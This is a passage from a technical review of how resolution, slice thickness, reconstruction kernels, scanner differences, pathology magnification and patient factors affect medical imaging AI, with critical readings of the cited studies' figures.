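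Narayanan and colleagues trained and tested at the same slice thickness, so train-test mismatch cannot explain the drop in the last row. The losses of 10 points at 5 mm and 28 points at 10 mm are therefore estimates of information loss. As in other retraining experiments, these estimates are upper limits, because a modern network trained on more than their 112 scans might find nodules that this detector missed. The test set had only 116 nodules, and the confidence intervals at 1.25 and 5 mm overlap.

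The Fujifilm detector did better on thin slices partly because it marked more places. It made 323 marks at 5 mm and 494 at 1 mm, and false alarms rose from 2.8 to 5.2 per scan. Lowering the detector's confidence threshold on the 5 mm slices might have found some of the missing nodules with the same increase in false alarms. The radiologists also compiled their list of real nodules from the 1 mm slices, which favours that thickness.

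Slices thinner than 1 mm did not help. At 0.25 mm the Fujifilm detector found 86.7% of nodules, fewer than at 1 mm, although the difference could be due to chance. Higashibori and colleagues cite the extra noise, which hid some faint nodules, and the detector's training data, which contained no 0.25 mm slices. The pixels within each slice were still about 0.7 mm wide, so the images gained detail in only one direction. The manufacturer recommended 5 mm slices, at which the detector missed about a fifth of the nodules.

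Thicker slices reduce sensitivity mostly for small nodules. For nodules of 4 to 10 mm, the Fujifilm detector's sensitivity fell from 89.3% with 1 mm slices to 72.7% with 5 mm slices. Soliman grouped nodules by the ratio of slice spacing to nodule diameter and found sensitivities of 92.4% for ratios below 0.5, 78.0% for ratios between 0.5 and 1, and 61.4% for ratios above 1. This drop reflects both slice spacing and nodule size, because small nodules are harder to find at any slice thickness.

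The partial volume effect should also make detection depend on where a nodule happens to lie, since a nodule centred in a slice keeps twice the contrast of one that straddles a boundary. At 5 mm, RetinaNet found 61.9% of the nodules closest to straddling and 79.5% of those in an intermediate position, but only 65.9% of the best-centred nodules, which should have had the highest rate. Soliman reports that the confidence intervals for the two lower groups do not overlap with that of the intermediate group, but the published intervals do (54.4–71.9% and 55.7–76.1% for the lower groups, 69.9–87.7% for the intermediate one). The effect of position is therefore plausible but unproven.

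A common remedy for varying slice thickness is to resample every scan to the same spacing. This removes one form of resolution shift by giving objects a consistent size in voxels, but it does not equalise detail, because a 5 mm slice interpolated to 1 mm steps is still blurred over 5 mm. Detail becomes comparable only if the software also thickens the thin slices. Narayanan and colleagues compared three ways of handling a collection with both 1.25 and 2.5 mm scans: training on all scans unchanged, training only on scans that matched the test scan, and resampling everything to 2.5 mm. Resampling gave the best accuracy and used the least memory and time. It lost little useful detail, because their detector did as well at 2.5 mm as at 1.25 mm. If the collection also contained 5 mm scans, resampling everything to 5 mm would discard detail that detectors use.

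### Reconstruction kernels

A CT scanner creates a slice by projecting its measurements back across the image from every angle. Doing this directly would blur the image heavily, so the software first amplifies fine detail, which also amplifies noise. The reconstruction kernel sets the strength of this amplification. A soft kernel gives smooth images with blurred edges, while a sharp one gives crisp, noisy images in which edges can overshoot, appearing brighter than the tissue really is.

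In Mao and colleagues' screening scans, changing the kernel had little effect on whether the Coreline software detected a nodule but often changed how it classified the nodule. Their analysis focused on the nodule that determines a patient's follow-up, which was present in 111 of the 300 patients. The software detected 87.4% of these nodules with a medium-soft kernel and 82.0% with a sharp one, a difference that could be due to chance. Among the detected nodules that the software also ranked as the largest in the scan, it agreed with the radiologists on nodule type in 50 of 57 cases with the medium-soft kernel but only 11 of 62 with the sharp one. In 46 of the 62 sharp-kernel cases, it labelled a solid nodule as calcified. Edge overshoot and noise are likely causes, because they can brighten parts of a nodule and calcium appears very bright on CT.

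The error matters because calcified nodules are usually benign and the screening rules exclude them. With the sharp kernel, the software flagged only 31.5% of patients with a relevant nodule, down from 77.5%. In 58 of the 76 scans it missed, it had found the nodule but dismissed it as calcified. The soft kernel caused the opposite error. In 2 mm slices, the software mistook 16 of 53 solid nodules for ground-glass, compared with 8 of 55 with the medium-soft kernel. The radiologists had judged nodule type on medium-soft images, which favours that kernel somewhat, but this can hardly explain a difference of 70 points. Two of the study's authors work for Coreline, though the result is unfavourable to its product.

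Kernels also affect size measurements. Soliman (2026), in *Acquisition state behaves as a structured, measurable variable governing lung-nodule AI*, compared soft and sharp reconstructions of the same scans from an American screening trial. Across 155 nodules, RetinaNet's diameter measurements changed by 0.27 mm on average, and eight nodules (5.2%) crossed the 6 mm or 8 mm thresholds at which guidelines recommend different follow-up. In a larger set of 367 nodules, 12% of those between 6 and 10 mm changed category and none above 10 mm did. Because volume grows with the cube of the diameter, an extra 0.27 mm adds 14% to the volume of a 6 mm nodule. *Development of a lung nodule volumetry tool for quality assurance assessment* identifies kernel and slice thickness as the main technical influences on measured volume, and supports slices of 1.25 mm or less.

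RetinaNet's confidence did not differ significantly between the two kernels, but the comparison included only nodules that the detector had found with both, so it excluded any nodule missed with one of them. Mao and colleagues' test is better evidence that kernels affect detection little, because it started from a list of nodules made by radiologists.

A developer who relied on Soliman's simulated kernels would have overestimated the measurement errors and underestimated the change in texture. The simulation changed nodule diameters by about 1 mm, nearly four times as much as the real kernels did, but it changed the fine texture only about an eighth as much.

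A sharp kernel harms performance mainly because its images differ from those the software was trained on, since a sharp image contains at least as much detail as a soft one. The simplest remedy is to give the software images made with the kernel its developers used for validation. When only sharp images remain, smoothing them should approximate a soft reconstruction, although neither study tested this. Converting soft images to sharp ones is harder because sharpening can only partly restore the fine detail that a soft kernel suppresses.

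Hospitals cannot always identify the kernel from the file. In scans of a test object, the header field for the kernel read "STANDARD" for two reconstruction methods that produced different noise and texture. Soliman distinguished them from four simple pixel measurements, with an AUC of 0.995, and separated soft from sharp kernels in patients' scans with an AUC of about 0.95. Such a check could warn a hospital that incoming scans no longer resemble those used for validation.

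### Super-resolution of thick slices

If an archive has only thick slices, a super-resolution network can estimate the thin ones. Kim and colleagues averaged every four slices of 1 mm chest scans into one 4 mm slice and trained a network to reverse the operation. The training also rewarded output that a second network could not distinguish from real thin slices. Two experts then outlined 304 nodules by hand in the thick, generated and true thin slices. Nodule volumes in the thick slices differed from those in the true thin slices by 52.2% on average, compared with 15.7% for the generated slices. The number of nodules in the wrong risk category fell from 31 to 8, which raised agreement from 90% to 97%. The paper reports a 74% increase in agreement, but 74% is the fall in errors.

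The result is optimistic for two reasons. The test slices came from the same averaging procedure as the training slices, whereas a real scanner's thick slices also differ in noise, reconstruction kernel and spacing. At least one author is also affiliated with ClariPi, a medical imaging company, so independent testing would carry more weight.

In *Deep Learning-Based Slice Thickness Reduction for Computer-Aided Detection of Lung Nodules*, Jeong, Park and colleagues (2024) tested a nodule detector on real scans with 5 mm slices and on the same scans converted to 1 mm slices. Both the detector and the conversion software came from VUNO, which employed several of the authors. At two false alarms per scan, the detector found 82.6% of nodules in the original scans and 91.6% in the converted ones. The gain was larger for nodules under 6 mm.

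Conversion adds no new measurements of the patient, so the evidence for the extra nodules must have been in the original slices. This suggests that a good part of the loss at 5 mm is due to mismatch. Jeong and colleagues cite an earlier test in which conversion raised sensitivity from 79.2% to 88.9%, while true 1 mm slices gave 92.0%. If the false-alarm rates were similar, conversion recovered about three quarters of the loss. That makes it hard to attribute all of Narayanan and colleagues' 10-point drop to information loss. Their older detector may have made poor use of thick slices.

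The task here is easier than in *LR0.FM*, where super-resolution reduced the accuracy of general-purpose models on tiny photographs. The network adds detail in only one direction, by a factor of four or five, and has learned from the same kind of image. It can still invent detail. When Kim and colleagues gave their network one slice at a time instead of 16, it misdrew a vessel passing through a ground-glass nodule, and the nodule appeared to have a solid part. Doctors treat nodules of that type as more likely to be malignant. The 16-slice version did not make this error, and two radiologists saw no artefacts in its output, though they could have missed false detail that looked realistic.

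The VUNO software also changed some nodules from ground-glass to partly solid. Jeong and colleagues interpret this as a correction of partial volume blur, which may be right, but they had no true thin slices from these patients to check. In another case, conversion made a ground-glass nodule appear to touch a vessel, and the detector no longer found it. Running the detector on both the original and converted scans would guard against such losses but would also produce more false alarms. A doctor who bases a decision on a nodule's solid part would still need a real thin-slice scan.

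### MRI voxels and training on synthetic scans

MRI resolution is harder to change after the scan. The scanner measures the image's spatial frequencies, from broad patterns to fine ones, and the highest one it measures limits how fine the detail can be. Scanners often interpolate the result onto a denser grid, so a higher pixel count doesn't always mean finer detail.

Small voxels cost signal and time. The signal from a voxel is proportional to its volume, while averaging repeated measurements improves the ratio of signal to noise only with the square root of the measuring time:

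signal-to-noise ratio ∝ voxel volume × √(measuring time)

In MRI, halving a voxel's width, height and depth leaves an eighth of the signal, and restoring the original signal-to-noise ratio would make the scan 64 times as long. Hospitals therefore often combine fine pixels with thick slices. A voxel of 1 × 1 × 5 mm gives five times the signal of a 1 mm cube, and reaching the same signal-to-noise ratio with 1 mm cubes would take 25 times as long. The resulting images look sharp within each slice but blurred or stepped when viewed from the side.

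Scans of the same organ can differ in voxel shape, slice direction and contrast, and collecting labelled examples of every combination is impractical. *A Learning Strategy for Contrast-agnostic MRI Segmentation* (2020) introduced SynthSeg, a convolutional network that outlines brain structures after training only on synthetic scans. Training starts from maps that label each voxel with its brain structure. For each batch, software assigns random brightness values to the structures and generates scans, many of them unrealistic. Since brightness no longer identifies a structure, the network has to learn shape and position. It worked on four types of MRI contrast. Even within one type, it performed better on new datasets than a network trained on real images of that type.

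*SynthSeg* (Billot, Greve and colleagues, 2021) extended the method, which already handled any contrast, to handle any resolution. The generator also blurs and resamples each synthetic scan to a random slice thickness and spacing, while the map used as the correct answer stays sharp. The network learns how the same anatomy looks at many resolutions, which directly addresses mismatch. Where a thick slice has blurred a boundary beyond recovery, the network draws the most likely one, given the brains it has learned from. This is reasonable for structures that every brain has, but riskier for a small lesion, whose presence and shape can't be predicted from the rest of the anatomy.

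### Chest radiographs and the size of the network's input

A radiograph is a single projection with no slices, and the spacing of the detector's elements sets its sampling interval. *Assessing the Impact of Image Resolution on Deep Learning* gives about 2000 × 2500 pixels as the typical size of a digital chest radiograph, which is one pixel every 0.17 mm on a standard 35 × 43 cm detector. Developers often shrink the image to 224 × 224 pixels to save memory. This leaves one pixel for every hundred in the original, each covering about 1.6 × 1.9 mm. A line 0.5 mm wide keeps about a third of its contrast in a pixel 1.6 mm across.

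The 224-pixel convention comes from photographs of everyday objects, which can still be told apart after shrinking. An early test on radiographs seemed to support fairly small inputs. Health Imaging's *Experts urge radiology to be more cognizant of image resolution’s impact* describes the work of Sabottke and Spieler (2020), who trained two convolutional networks on a large public collection at several image sizes. AUCs for eight findings, including an enlarged heart, fluid and nodules, were highest between 256 and 448 pixels a side. Small nodules benefited from higher resolution more than large masses did.

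More recent work gives a stronger reason to use large inputs. *Sharpness Matters. Rethinking the Impact of Image Resolution on Medical Image Classification*, a conference abstract by Kulkarni and Yi from St. Jude Children's Research Hospital, examines how input size affects the recognition of pneumothorax, a collapsed lung whose main sign is a thin line at the lung's edge. They trained a network at six sizes from 64 to 1024 pixels, tuning the training separately for each, and tested it on held-out images from the same collection and on 726 images from elsewhere. Raising the input from 224 to 1024 pixels increased the AUC from 0.90 to 0.97 on the held-out images and from 0.68 to 0.84 on the external ones.

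The gain on external images was more than twice as large, so a test on familiar images alone would have understated the harm from shrinking. The difference may arise because a network that cannot detect the thin line relies on other clues, such as a chest drain, whose use differs between hospitals. The high-resolution networks' heat maps overlapped more with the areas that radiologists had outlined, which fits this explanation but does not prove it. The abstract reports an AUC gap of less than 0.08 between familiar and external images at 1024 pixels, but the AUCs it gives differ by 0.13.

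Each network was tested at the input size it was trained on, so a size mismatch cannot explain these differences. They reflect both lost detail and how well the network's layers suit each size. The best input size depends on the finding, and 224 pixels is evidently too few for pneumothorax. *MetaChest*, a study of learning from few radiographs, still describes the general choice of size as an open question.

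### When the scanner or hospital changes

When a model is used at a new hospital, usually far more than resolution changes. The scanners may produce different noise and contrast, and the patients may have different diseases or more advanced ones. Scanner differences especially affect MRI because its brightness values have no fixed scale like the Hounsfield units used in CT. Timing settings, such as the interval between radio pulses, change how bright each tissue looks relative to the others.

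*Deep Learning-Based Stage-Wise Risk Stratification for Early Lung Adenocarcinoma in CT Images* (Gong, Liu and colleagues, 2021) reports a large drop in accuracy between two hospitals whose scans differed slightly in slice thickness. The team trained a network on 1,476 ground-glass nodules from one Chinese hospital, tuned it at a second and tested it at two others. At the test hospital where slices averaged 1.15 mm, the network's AUC was 0.76 for separating benign from malignant nodules and 0.96 for separating invasive from less advanced cancers. At the other, where slices averaged 1.73 mm, the AUCs were 0.68 and 0.74. Gong and colleagues attribute the decline to the thicker slices. Differences in voxel size cannot be the cause, because the team had already resampled all scans to 1 mm voxels.

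But the nodules in the two sets also differed. Those with a solid part made up 64.1% of the thicker-slice set, 13.4% of the thinner-slice set and 25.9% of the training set. Over half the nodules in the thicker-slice set were larger than 10 mm, compared with about a fifth in the thinner-slice set. In detection tests on the same patients, doubling the slice thickness from 1 to 2 mm made little difference. Judging invasiveness may need finer detail than detection does, but a 0.6 mm difference in thickness is unlikely to explain most of the 0.22 drop in AUC.

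Guo, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *The Impact of Scanner Domain Shift on Deep Learning Performance*, compared the effect of changing scanner manufacturer across MRI, X-ray and CT. They divided seven public datasets by manufacturer, trained networks on one group and tested them on both, repeating each experiment with ten random splits. When the manufacturer changed, the AUC fell by an average of 0.097 for MRI, 0.067 for X-ray and 0.02 for CT.

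The ranking is based on few cases. Most of the average MRI loss comes from a single network trained on prostate scans from Siemens machines. Its AUC fell from 0.791 to 0.505, which is chance level, on scans from other manufacturers' machines. Without this network, the average MRI loss is 0.034. A network trained on the other manufacturers' prostate scans lost only 0.035 on Siemens scans. The X-ray average comes from one dataset, with losses of 0.018 in one direction and 0.116 in the other. Different manufacturers' scanners also imaged different patients, and the prostate scans came from three hospitals, so the scanner may not have caused even the large drop.

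None of these averages isolates the effect of resolution. Guo and colleagues attribute the small loss in CT to its more standardised settings, and its fixed brightness scale probably helps too. CT settings can still cause harm when the average loss between manufacturers is small, because each manufacturer's group can contain many kernels and slice thicknesses. In Mao and colleagues' study, all the scans came from one model of Siemens scanner, yet changing only the kernel cut the share of relevant patients whom the software flagged by more than half.

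## Magnification and scanners in digital pathology

Pathologists diagnose most cancers from thin sections of tissue, stained and mounted on glass. A slide scanner photographs each section through a microscope objective and joins the pictures into a whole-slide image, often about 100,000 pixels a side. Few networks can take in an image that large, so software shrinks it to a chosen magnification and cuts it into patches, commonly 224 × 224 pixels. The detail in a patch therefore depends on both the scanner and the magnification the developer chooses.

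### From the objective to the patch

A scanner's sampling interval in microns per pixel (mpp) is the width of a sensor pixel divided by the magnification of the optics. With sensor pixels 10 µm wide and 40-fold magnification, the interval is 0.25 mpp. Labels such as "40×" are approximate. *Generalisation of automatic tumour segmentation in histopathological whole-slide images* (Skrede, Pradhan and colleagues, 2026) used two scanners at 40×, one recording 0.253 mpp and the other 0.227. A cell nucleus 8 µm across is 32 pixels wide in the first scan and 35 in the second.

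Sharpness depends on the objective's numerical aperture, which measures how wide a cone of light it collects. With an aperture of 0.75 and green light, the lens can pass stripes as close as about 0.37 µm apart. A 0.25 mpp grid can represent stripes as close as 0.5 µm apart, so the lens and sensor are roughly matched.

The same aperture leaves a depth of field of only about 1 µm. Typical tissue sections are about 5 µm thick (Kohlberger, Liu and colleagues, *Whole-Slide Image Focus Quality*, 2019), so some of the tissue is usually out of focus. Uneven sections make this worse because scanners move too fast to refocus everywhere, according to *Preparing data for pathological artificial intelligence with clinical-grade performance* (2022). By simple geometry, a point 2 µm from the focal plane blurs into a disc about 2.3 µm wide, which spans about nine pixels at 0.25 mpp but about one at 2.0 mpp.

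Changing the magnification of a patch changes how much tissue it shows as well as how finely:

| Microns per pixel | Tissue across a 224-pixel patch | Width of an 8 µm nucleus |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 56 µm | 32 pixels |
| 0.5 | 112 µm | 16 pixels |
| 1.0 | 224 µm | 8 pixels |
| 2.0 | 448 µm | 4 pixels |

At 2.0 mpp, a patch covers 64 times the area it covers at 0.25 mpp. The texture inside the nuclei disappears, but the shape of whole glands becomes visible. Shrinking a chest radiograph only removes detail, whereas a coarser patch of tissue can be easier to classify. A small network described below classified six kinds of breast lesion with 33% accuracy at 0.25 mpp and 46% at 2.0 mpp. We therefore cannot estimate information loss from differences in accuracy between magnifications.

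### Gaps between the training magnifications

Most recent pathology software builds on foundation models, large networks that learn from unlabelled patches and turn each new patch into a list of features. Developers then train a small classifier on those features for each task. Many foundation models learn from equal numbers of patches at 0.25, 0.5, 1.0 and 2.0 mpp. *Mind the Gap* (2026) examines these models at the magnifications in between.

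The paper estimates how much training benefits each magnification *y* with a simple formula:

*S*(*y*) = ∫ *p*(*x*) *K*(*x*, *y*) d*x*, for *x* from 0.25 to 2.0 mpp

Here *p*(*x*) is the share of training patches at magnification *x*, and *K*(*x*, *y*) is how far learning at *x* carries over to *y*. The researchers set *K* = (min(*x*, *y*) / max(*x*, *y*))². This is the fraction of the larger patch's tissue that the smaller one covers when both have the same centre. With a quarter of the patches at each standard magnification, the signal at 1.5 mpp is

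*S*(1.5) = ¼ × [(0.25/1.5)² + (0.5/1.5)² + (1.0/1.5)² + (1.5/2.0)²] = ¼ × (0.028 + 0.111 + 0.444 + 0.563) = 0.286

The same sum gives 0.391 at 1.0 mpp, which is in the training set. The value at 1.5 mpp is almost exactly the lowest in the range, and the formula gives an equally low value near 0.33 mpp.

The proposed remedy is continuous sampling, which draws each training patch's magnification at random from the whole range. Software crops and resizes the image to produce the patch. For example, to get a 224-pixel patch at 1.5 mpp from an image at 1.0 mpp, it crops a 336-pixel patch and shrinks it to 224 pixels. Continuous sampling raises *S*(1.5) to 0.50 and requires no extra computation.

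To test the idea, the researchers trained three small vision transformers (ViT-S) for each sampling method on patches from 200,000 slides. They froze the networks, trained classifiers on the features at only the four standard magnifications, and tested them at seven. The table shows the results for a linear classifier on 16 cancer subtypes, where guessing would give about 6%. The accuracies are averaged over the subtypes, and the signals are calculated from the formula.

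| Microns per pixel | Signal, four magnifications | Signal, continuous | Accuracy, four magnifications, % | Accuracy, continuous, % |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.33 | 0.13 | 19.9 | 20.3 |
| 0.375 | 0.30 | 0.22 | 19.2 | 21.3 |
| 0.5 | 0.39 | 0.30 | 23.1 | 24.1 |
| 0.75 | 0.31 | 0.41 | 22.4 | 25.9 |
| 1.0 | 0.39 | 0.47 | 25.8 | 26.8 |
| 1.5 | 0.29 | 0.50 | 22.9 | 26.5 |
| 2.0 | 0.33 | 0.38 | 24.7 | 26.2 |

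The networks trained at four magnifications did worse at 1.5 mpp than at either 1.0 or 2.0. A patch at 1.5 mpp has more detail than one at 2.0 and more context than one at 1.0, so a lack of either is unlikely to be the cause. Continuous sampling raised accuracy on the same patches by 3.6 points, so at least that much of the loss came from a mismatch between training and test magnifications. Continuous sampling also uses more coarse patches (57% are above 1.0 mpp, instead of 25%), but this cannot be the main reason for the gain, because accuracy rose by only 1.0 point at 1.0 mpp and 1.5 points at 2.0.

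The largest gain at 1.5 mpp, 4.4 points, came from a version that maximises the total signal while keeping the magnifications spread out. It samples patches near 1.3 mpp about twice as often as patches at 0.25 mpp. The benefit varied with the test. On the six breast lesions, plain continuous sampling gained 3.9 points at 1.5 mpp with a classifier that compares each patch with its most similar training patches, but only 0.2 points with a linear classifier.

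Some results did not fit the theory. The formula gives continuous sampling much less signal than the standard method at 0.25 mpp, yet continuous sampling was no less accurate there and was more accurate at 0.375 and 0.5 mpp. Another version of continuous sampling took extra patches near 0.25 and 2.0 mpp to raise the lowest signal. This improved the worst score on RankMe, a measure of how many independent directions the features use. But this version was less accurate than plain continuous sampling at 2.0 mpp (25.2% versus 26.2%) and no better at 0.25 mpp. The researchers suggest that telling cancer subtypes apart may not need the finest detail, and that counting dividing cells might show a benefit.

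They also chose between two versions of *K* partly by how well each matched the RankMe scores. The rejected version predicted shallower dips, so the close agreement between theory and measurement is weaker evidence than it looks. The accuracy gains don't depend on that choice. The limits the paper lists include its focus on cancer subtypes, its small networks, and its study of magnification in isolation, although stains and scanners also vary.

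Published models show the same pattern on a different scale. UNI, Prov-GigaPath and Virchow, all trained mainly at 0.5 mpp, scored up to 12 points lower than Virchow2 on the cancer subtypes at 2.0 mpp. Virchow2 was trained on all four standard magnifications. Between those magnifications, its scores fell at most about 1.5 points below a straight line drawn between its scores at the neighbouring ones. The 12-point gap may not come from magnification alone, because the models also differ in training data and design. For developers choosing among existing models, it helps to compare them at the magnification the task will use. UNI2-h, for example, was strongest at 0.25 and 0.5 mpp, while Atlas did better at 1.0 to 2.0. Some of the paper's researchers are affiliated with Aignostics, a company that helped develop Atlas.

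### The same tissue on different scanners

Scanners also differ in colour, contrast, sharpness and compression, and two large tests disagree on how much this matters. In *Pathology Foundation Models are Scanner Sensitive*, Carloni, Brattoli and colleagues (2025) scanned 323 lung cancer specimens on six scanners at 40×, and again on one of them at 20×. They used five foundation models to predict whether each tumour had an EGFR gene mutation, which guides the choice of drug. For each model and specimen, they divided the standard deviation of the scores across scanners by the size of the average score. The mean of this ratio over 224 test specimens ranged from 0.32 to 0.45 across the models.

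Between the 20× and 40× scans from a single scanner, the ratio was 0.12 to 0.17. The ratio across the six scans was 2.5 to 3.5 times as large. Scores from six scans naturally spread more widely than scores from two, but if the scores are normally distributed, that explains a factor of about 1.5 at most. Changing the scanner therefore altered the predictions more than halving the magnification did, which suggests that much of the scanner effect has little to do with mpp.

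The ratio does not show how many patients would get a different result. It becomes very large when the average score is near zero, and if all the scores are positive, adding the same positive amount to each would lower the ratio without changing how the patients rank.

Skrede and colleagues found that the choice of scanner had almost no effect on how well their model outlined tumours. They trained a convolutional network on 20,270 whole-slide images of four cancer types, made on two scanners. When they tested it on colorectal cancers scanned on five devices, the mean Dice score ranged only from 82.9% to 84.6%. One laboratory made all these scans and one pathologist drew all the reference outlines, which may have favoured the model. But the model also scored above 83% on four collections scanned elsewhere.

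The difference in task probably explains much of the disagreement. A tumour's outline follows the arrangement of thousands of cells, whereas a mutation may leave only faint signs in the tissue. Finding dividing cells also depends on small details. In *Quantifying the Scanner-Induced Domain Gap in Mitosis Detection* (Aubreville, 2021), the average F1 score, which accounts for both missed cells and false alarms, fell from 0.683 for models trained on the same scanner as the test images to 0.325 for models trained on one other scanner.

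Skrede and colleagues also shrank every scan to 1 mpp, which gave cells a consistent size and removed much of the difference in sharpness. Suppose two scanners have Gaussian blurs that are 0.5 µm and 0.7 µm wide at half their height. Stripes 1 µm apart keep 41% of their contrast on the first scanner and 17% on the second. At 1 mpp, the finest stripes that remain are 2 µm apart, and these keep 80% and 65%. Carloni and colleagues do not report rescaling their scans to a common mpp.

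Rescaling alone is not enough, though. Wilm, Fragoso and colleagues (2022), in an unrelated paper also called *Mind the Gap*, segmented skin tumours from dogs at 4 mpp, where differences in sharpness should hardly matter. The mIoU of a network trained on one scanner still ranged from 0.76 to 0.84 across five devices. For a single class, that corresponds to Dice scores of about 86% to 91%, a spread of 5 points, compared with 1.7 for Skrede and colleagues. Colour or contrast is the more likely cause of this spread.

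The network scored lowest on images from the scanner used for training, so unfamiliarity with the scanner cannot explain the low score. It marked too little tumour on those images. Adding two more scanners to the training set raised the score on one unseen scanner from 0.78 to 0.85 but lowered it on the original scanner from 0.76 to 0.71. Training on varied scanners may have helped Skrede and colleagues, but it did not make scores more even across scanners in this smaller experiment, which had nine test tumours.

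How robust a model appears also depends on the metric. Mean Dice can stay level when gains on some slides offset losses on others, whereas the ratio that Carloni and colleagues used counts every such change. *Contrastive fine-tuning against stain and scanner bias improves robustness and downstream performance* (2026) cites a study by Thiringer and colleagues in which AUC stayed largely stable when the same slides were scanned on different scanners, but calibration shifted. A hospital that treats every patient above a fixed model score could therefore treat different patients after buying a new scanner, even if the model still ranks patients about as well as before.

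None of these experiments varied the task, the training set and the rescaling one at a time. Running the EGFR models on the same six sets of scans at both 0.25 and 1 mpp would show how much rescaling contributes.

### Training models to ignore the scanner

Scans of the same specimen from several scanners can also be used for training. Carloni and colleagues added a small network between the foundation model and the classifier, and trained it with a method they call ScanGen. The training makes features of the same specimen more similar across scanners, and features of different specimens on the same scanner less similar. With 54 training specimens, ScanGen reduced the variation between scanners by 8% to 69%, depending on the foundation model, and raised AUC for the mutation by 0.01 to 0.03. Training on three scanners was enough to reduce the variation across all six by 27%. Training on pairs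 of similar scanners from one manufacturer helped least.

ScanGen has to be trained again for each task. SPECTRA, the method introduced in *Contrastive fine-tuning against stain and scanner bias improves robustness and downstream performance*, adjusts the foundation model itself by adding weights that make up under 5% of the total. It is trained on sections of 46 tissue types that another team had prepared with 13 staining recipes and scanned on seven devices. In one test, seven adjusted models had to find the matching patch among 256 candidates from another scanner. The test used only combinations of scanner and stain that were absent from training. The models' success rates rose from 75–98% to over 99%, and the average AUC on 38 other classification tasks rose by 0.01 to 0.04.

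On one collection of cancer types, the adjustment reduced accuracy in 20 of 21 comparisons, by 5 points on average, and worsened calibration for four of the seven models. The models may have lost a shortcut, since hospital and cancer type are linked in that collection, or they may have lost useful biological information, and the experiments cannot distinguish between these explanations.

*Robustifying pathology foundation models via fine-tuning* (Filiot, Thaeter and colleagues, 2026) may help explain why such small adjustments work. In H-Optimus-0, which Carloni and colleagues also tested, changing the scanner moved the features of all patches in nearly the same direction and left their arrangement intact. The unadjusted model could match tissue reliably across scanners only in its last few blocks. After fine-tuning, it matched tissue equally well about eight blocks earlier. This resembles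 the finding in *LR0.FM* that low resolution disturbs a transformer's early layers most.

### Focus blur

Part of a slide can be out of focus while the rest is sharp, so poor focus cannot be inferred from the scanner's model or mpp. Kohlberger and colleagues trained a convolutional network, ConvFocus, to grade the focus of each small area of a slide in 30 steps. They then compared its grades with the results of LYNA, a detector of breast cancer that has spread to the lymph nodes, and found that LYNA's AUC fell steadily as focus worsened. Because out-of-focus areas may contain different tissue from sharp ones, the team also blurred all the test patches artificially, and AUC fell in the same way. On one slide, LYNA marked a whole blurred strip as free of tumour.

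ConvFocus also showed that simple simulations of blur can be misleading. When it was trained on sharp patches with only Gaussian blur added, its focus grades had a slightly negative correlation with a pathologist's, −0.27 on one scanner and −0.13 on another. Adding sensor noise and JPEG artefacts after the blur raised the correlations to 0.79 and 0.92. In a real scanner, the lens blurs the image before the sensor adds noise and the software compresses it, so a blurred scan still has crisp noise and compression block edges, which blurring a finished image would smooth away.

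That weakens the evidence from *Quality control stress test for deep learning-based diagnostic model in digital pathology*, which applied plain Gaussian blur to 50,000 tumour patches. The model missed 0.7% of them at the mildest setting and 5% at the next, which pathologists still found tolerable. A pathologist's judgement that a slide is sharp enough is therefore a poor guide to whether a model will classify it correctly. JPEG compression did much less harm, and the F1 score stayed above 95% of its baseline until JPEG quality fell below 15%.

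Scanning each slide at several depths would keep more tissue in focus, but Kohlberger and colleagues consider the extra time and storage impractical for routine use. They propose checking every scan with a focus map, so a laboratory can rescan a poorly focused slide before the pathologist opens it and can treat a detector's results in blurred areas with caution.

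## How the patient changes the resolution of a medical image

The same scanner, with the same settings, can produce images of different effective resolution for two patients. An image loses detail when the patient has a large body or a cloudy eye, or moves their head, and a hospital can't prevent this by standardising its equipment.

### Body size

In CT, pixel width is the field of view (the width of the region shown) divided by the number of pixels across the image, usually 512. A 350 mm field therefore gives pixels 0.68 mm wide, and a 500 mm field gives pixels 0.98 mm wide. A 6 mm nodule is about 9 pixels across and covers about 60 pixels in a patient scanned with the narrower field, but is about 6 pixels across and covers about 30 in a patient scanned with the wider one. Most patients differ less than this. In *1024-pixel image matrix for chest CT*, Euler, Martini and colleagues (2020)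 examined 100 patients whose fields averaged 332 mm, with a standard deviation of 36 mm. At 512 pixels across, fields one standard deviation below and above that average give pixels 0.58 and 0.72 mm wide.

Resampling every scan to the same spacing corrects the apparent size of the nodule. The reconstruction kernel determines whether the larger patient's scan has also lost detail. Euler and colleagues used a sharp kernel and reconstructed each scan on both a 512-pixel and a 1024-pixel grid. The finer grid gave sharper edges and 16% more noise, so the 512-pixel grid had been discarding detail. Even so, two radiologists could not follow the airways any further on the finer grid, though their counts agreed so poorly that they could have missed a small benefit. A soft kernel itself limits the detail, so a finer grid adds little.

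A hospital can also use the same measurements to reconstruct part of the chest with a smaller field of view. *Multi-instance learning based lung nodule system for assessment of CT quality* describes this as a way to increase pixel density and reduce partial volume effects without more radiation.

Large bodies also absorb more X-rays. An extra 10 cm of soft tissue lets through only about a seventh of the beam, which would raise the noise about 2.7 times if the scanner did not increase the dose. Most scanners increase it, but low-dose protocols limit the increase. In *Evaluating Lung Changes in Long COVID*, ultra-low-dose scans of obese patients were grainier and less sharp, and their quality fell as body mass index rose. Of the 21 ultra-low-dose scans that failed to show hazy patches in the lungs, 13 came from obese patients.

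Some tasks can be harder in smaller patients. *FocusedON-BC*, a network that outlines fat and muscle, had its lowest scores for fat in underweight patients. Their fat layers are thin, so a small error at the edge removes a large share of the layer. If a network outlines a 3-pixel layer one pixel too thin, its Dice score is 80%, while the same error on a 30-pixel layer gives 98%.

### Depth in ultrasound

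An ultrasound probe sends sound into the body and builds an image from the echoes. Soft tissue weakens sound by roughly 0.5 decibels per centimetre for each megahertz of frequency, and the sound has to travel in and back out:

loss in decibels ≈ frequency in MHz × depth in cm

At 7 MHz, an ultrasound echo from 5 cm deep loses about 35 decibels. If a thicker layer of fat puts the same organ at 10 cm, the loss doubles to 70 decibels, which makes the echo's power more than 3,000 times weaker. The operator can bring the loss back to 35 decibels by lowering the frequency to 3.5 MHz, but this doubles the wavelength from 0.22 to 0.44 mm and makes the image coarser.

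The blur grows most across the beam, where its width is roughly wavelength × depth / aperture. The aperture is the width of the probe's active surface. With a 20 mm aperture, the blur widens from 0.55 mm in the first patient to 2.2 mm in the second, a fourfold increase, because the depth and the wavelength both double. The operator also has to show a deeper region on the same screen, so the organ covers fewer pixels.

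### Cloudy lenses and small pupils

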